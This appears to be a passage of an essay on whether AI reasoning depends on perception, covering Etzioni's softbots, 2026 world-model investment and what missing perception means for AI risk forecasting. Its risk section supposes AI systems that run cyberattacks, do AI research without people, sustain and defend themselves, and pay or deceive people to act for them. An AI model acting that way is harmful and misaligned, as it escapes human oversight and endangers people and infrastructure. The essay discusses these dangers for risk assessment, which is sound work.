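Brooks argued around 1990 that AI should start from robots that sense and move. In his reply, *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), the computer scientist Oren Etzioni accepted for the sake of argument that researchers should study complete agents in real environments instead of isolated abilities, but he argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too. People use them every day, they change without warning, and an agent in one of them has to act on incomplete information. *Intelligence without Robots* therefore concludes that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research.

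Etzioni's other reasons were practical. Software agents, which he called softbots, cost less to build than robots, and experiments with them take less effort and expertise. Robot builders also have to deal with motors, slipping wheels and noisy sensors, and he complained that these problems get mixed up with the study of intelligence or even replace it. Building a softbot for UNIX had instead led his group to work on planning with incomplete information and on combining planning with action.

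*A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet* (Etzioni and Weld, 1994) describes a later version of the softbot, which acted by sending mail, transferring files and running commands. Its "sensors" were the search services of the early internet. Ma and Narayanan's imagined seller of code fixes is the same kind of agent, and so are the language models that people now test on tasks in a computer terminal.

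Brooks could have replied that a programmer has already divided a softbot's world into named files with known properties, while a robot must work out for itself where the cup ends and the table begins. This is a fair objection to treating software as a substitute for the physical world, but it does not show that an agent must learn to tell objects apart before it can learn to plan. Etzioni's weaker claim, that planning is cheaper to study in software, has held up very well.

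### The bets of 2026

Investors are now putting large sums behind the case for robots and cameras. *In Pursuit of Artificial General Intelligence, World Models Advance on Many Fronts*, a 2026 article in Chinese by Jiang, traces how quickly this investment arrived. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li founded World Labs in April 2024 to build AI with "spatial intelligence", and it raised $230 million within months. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised more than $1 billion in 2026 to build world models. Dina describes that sum as a seed round, which is normally a company's first and smallest round of funding.

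Some products are further from this aim than their names suggest. World Labs' Marble builds consistent 3D scenes from a text prompt, and DeepMind's Genie 3 builds environments that a user can walk through for a few minutes. Jiang in effect calls them a video generator and a game simulator, because an agent would use a true world model's predictions to choose what to do. DeepMind's Dreamer 4 comes closer. It learned a model of the game Minecraft from recordings of human players, then practised inside that model until it could mine diamonds, a task that takes thousands of actions.

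The researchers Jiang quotes disagree about how close world models would bring AI to general intelligence. Danijar Hafner, who led the work on Dreamer 4, thinks a system that can represent the rules of the world would be very close to AGI. LeCun considers a world model an essential part of an intelligent system, but not the whole of it. The cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum doubts that larger world models alone will reproduce human thought, which also includes layered causal explanations and ideas about other people's minds. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, worries that "world model" is becoming a label for everything AI still lacks.

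Jiang also describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model gave sensible routes but did badly when it had to make a detour, apparently because it had learned sequences of turns without a usable map of the streets. This is good evidence that a model can predict well and still represent its surroundings badly, but weaker evidence that models need cameras. A person could plan the detour from a paper map without seeing the road, so the model lacked a map, which it might have learned from better text or from practising detours.

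OpenAI and Anthropic have concentrated on models that write software and carry out research on a computer, which is closer to Etzioni's approach. Their leading models also accept images, so no leading laboratory is testing whether text alone is enough. DeepSeek's main series comes closest to such a test, but it may not stay text-only.

### Money and the order of work

If a system had to perceive the world to reason well, spending on larger text-trained models would eventually stop producing better reasoning, and investors should move that money to video, robots and world models. If perception is unnecessary for reasoning, AMI Labs and World Labs could still be good investments, because a warehouse robot has to see its surroundings. Their commercial success or failure would therefore not show whether LeCun is right about intelligence.

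Brooks proposed building sensing and movement first and letting reasoning follow. Laboratories that begin with software could take a different route, since a system that is good at AI research could help design better vision and robots. Han and colleagues' experiments give this route some support on a small scale, because learning to reason from text later helped their models with pictures.

However, automated researchers could improve the learning method quickly and still have to wait for data from real kitchens. A program can run its tests thousands of times an hour, but a robot has to wait for physical actions, such as a dishwasher door opening. Practising inside a learned model, as Dreamer 4 does for Minecraft, shortens the wait only as far as the model is accurate, and a kitchen is far less regular than Minecraft. It would therefore be unwise to put off all the physical work until software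 agents are ready to do it.

### Missing perception as a brake

Forecasters can conclude little about how far off powerful AI is from the argument that AI systems see badly and general intelligence requires seeing well. GPT-5 lost 43 points out of 100 in Hendrycks and colleagues' own scoring. Sight, hearing and the parts of working memory that use them account for 16 of those points, and may also account for a few of the 7 lost for speed. The largest single gap was the complete lack of long-term memory storage, which a camera would not fix.

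Improvements in the score are just as easy to misread. The score rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, and 12 of those points came from sight, hearing and the related parts of working memory. Anyone who extended that trend would partly be forecasting better perception, such as improved speech recognition.

For risk, it makes more sense to consider particular dangers than to wait for AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after it, and a lack of perception would hold them back to very different degrees:

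- "Cyberwarfare AI" could run sophisticated attacks on infrastructure such as power grids. Most of this work consists of typing commands and reading the results, so poor eyesight is hardly a brake.
- "Recursive AI" could carry out all of AI research and development without people. Much of that is code, mathematics and text, though charts and physical hardware also come into it.
- "Pandemic AI" could design and produce a dangerous pathogen. Producing one takes work in a laboratory, which is a real obstacle for a system with no body unless people do that part.
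- "Self-Sustaining AI" could operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend itself. It would depend on machines that somebody has to power and repair, but it might pay people to do this.
- "Replacement AI" could do almost every job better and more cheaply than people. Hendrycks and colleagues include physical jobs here, so this is where weak perception and clumsy robots matter most.

Researchers who rely on missing perception in a risk assessment should state which danger it is supposed to prevent. They should also consider whether a willing or deceived person could see and act for the system, as the human partner does for Ma and Narayanan's agent, and how long the system will lack perception. Developers can connect a vision encoder to a finished language model with far less training than the language model needed, so a system that cannot see at the time of the assessment may soon be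 able to. Progress on handling objects reliably has been much slower, so the lack of that skill is a more dependable limit on what a system can do in jobs that require it.

Morris and colleagues note that the order in which an AI system becomes strong at different skills may have serious implications. One likely order is that a system becomes expert at programming and research long before it is competent in a kitchen. People who expect AI to develop as a child does, learning to see and handle objects before learning algebra, might see clumsy household robots and wrongly conclude that there is plenty of time to prepare.

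If the perception-first view is right and reasoning learned mainly from text has a ceiling, improvement on long tasks in software and research should slow down even as developers add computation. METR's measurements up to November 2026 show no such slowdown, but most of its tasks involve software, where such a ceiling would probably appear last. Tasks in experimental science or engineering would be a better test.

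### Why pursue both

Turing advised trying both approaches partly because he did not know the answer. There are now more specific reasons to follow his advice. One is that including some perception takes fairly little extra computation, as Wu and colleagues found with images in their July 2026 study. Models trained with images may also get somewhat better at spatial problems, and they can read the diagrams and charts that fill scientific papers. A developer who is unsure whether reasoning benefits from sight therefore has good reason to include some perception anyway.

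The two programmes are also good at different things. Software provides cheap, fast and exact feedback, which suits the study of planning, proof and long projects. Work with robots and video exposes failures that text-based tests can miss, such as the weak grasp of everyday physics in models that can explain Newton's laws. LeCun's view of reasoning would gain support if a world model helped a language model to plan a detour or diagnose a broken machine from a written description. It would be evidence against his view if a text-trained planner needed no more practice than a video-trained one to load a dishwasher. Researchers need to build both kinds of system to make these comparisons.

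The strongest objection to pursuing both directions is that researchers, computers and money are limited, and splitting them may achieve less than concentrating on one. That would be a good reason for a small company to specialise, as AMI Labs has. It is a weaker reason for the whole field, or a government that funds research, to back one side, especially while the question of which side is right is still partly open. Another objection is that giving a capable system eyes, hands and better physical judgement makes it less safe by removing one of the few remaining limits on what it can do alone. This applies mainly to robots and to systems that act without supervision. A world model for testing bridge designs, or a model that reads X-rays for a doctor, adds perception without much freedom to act.
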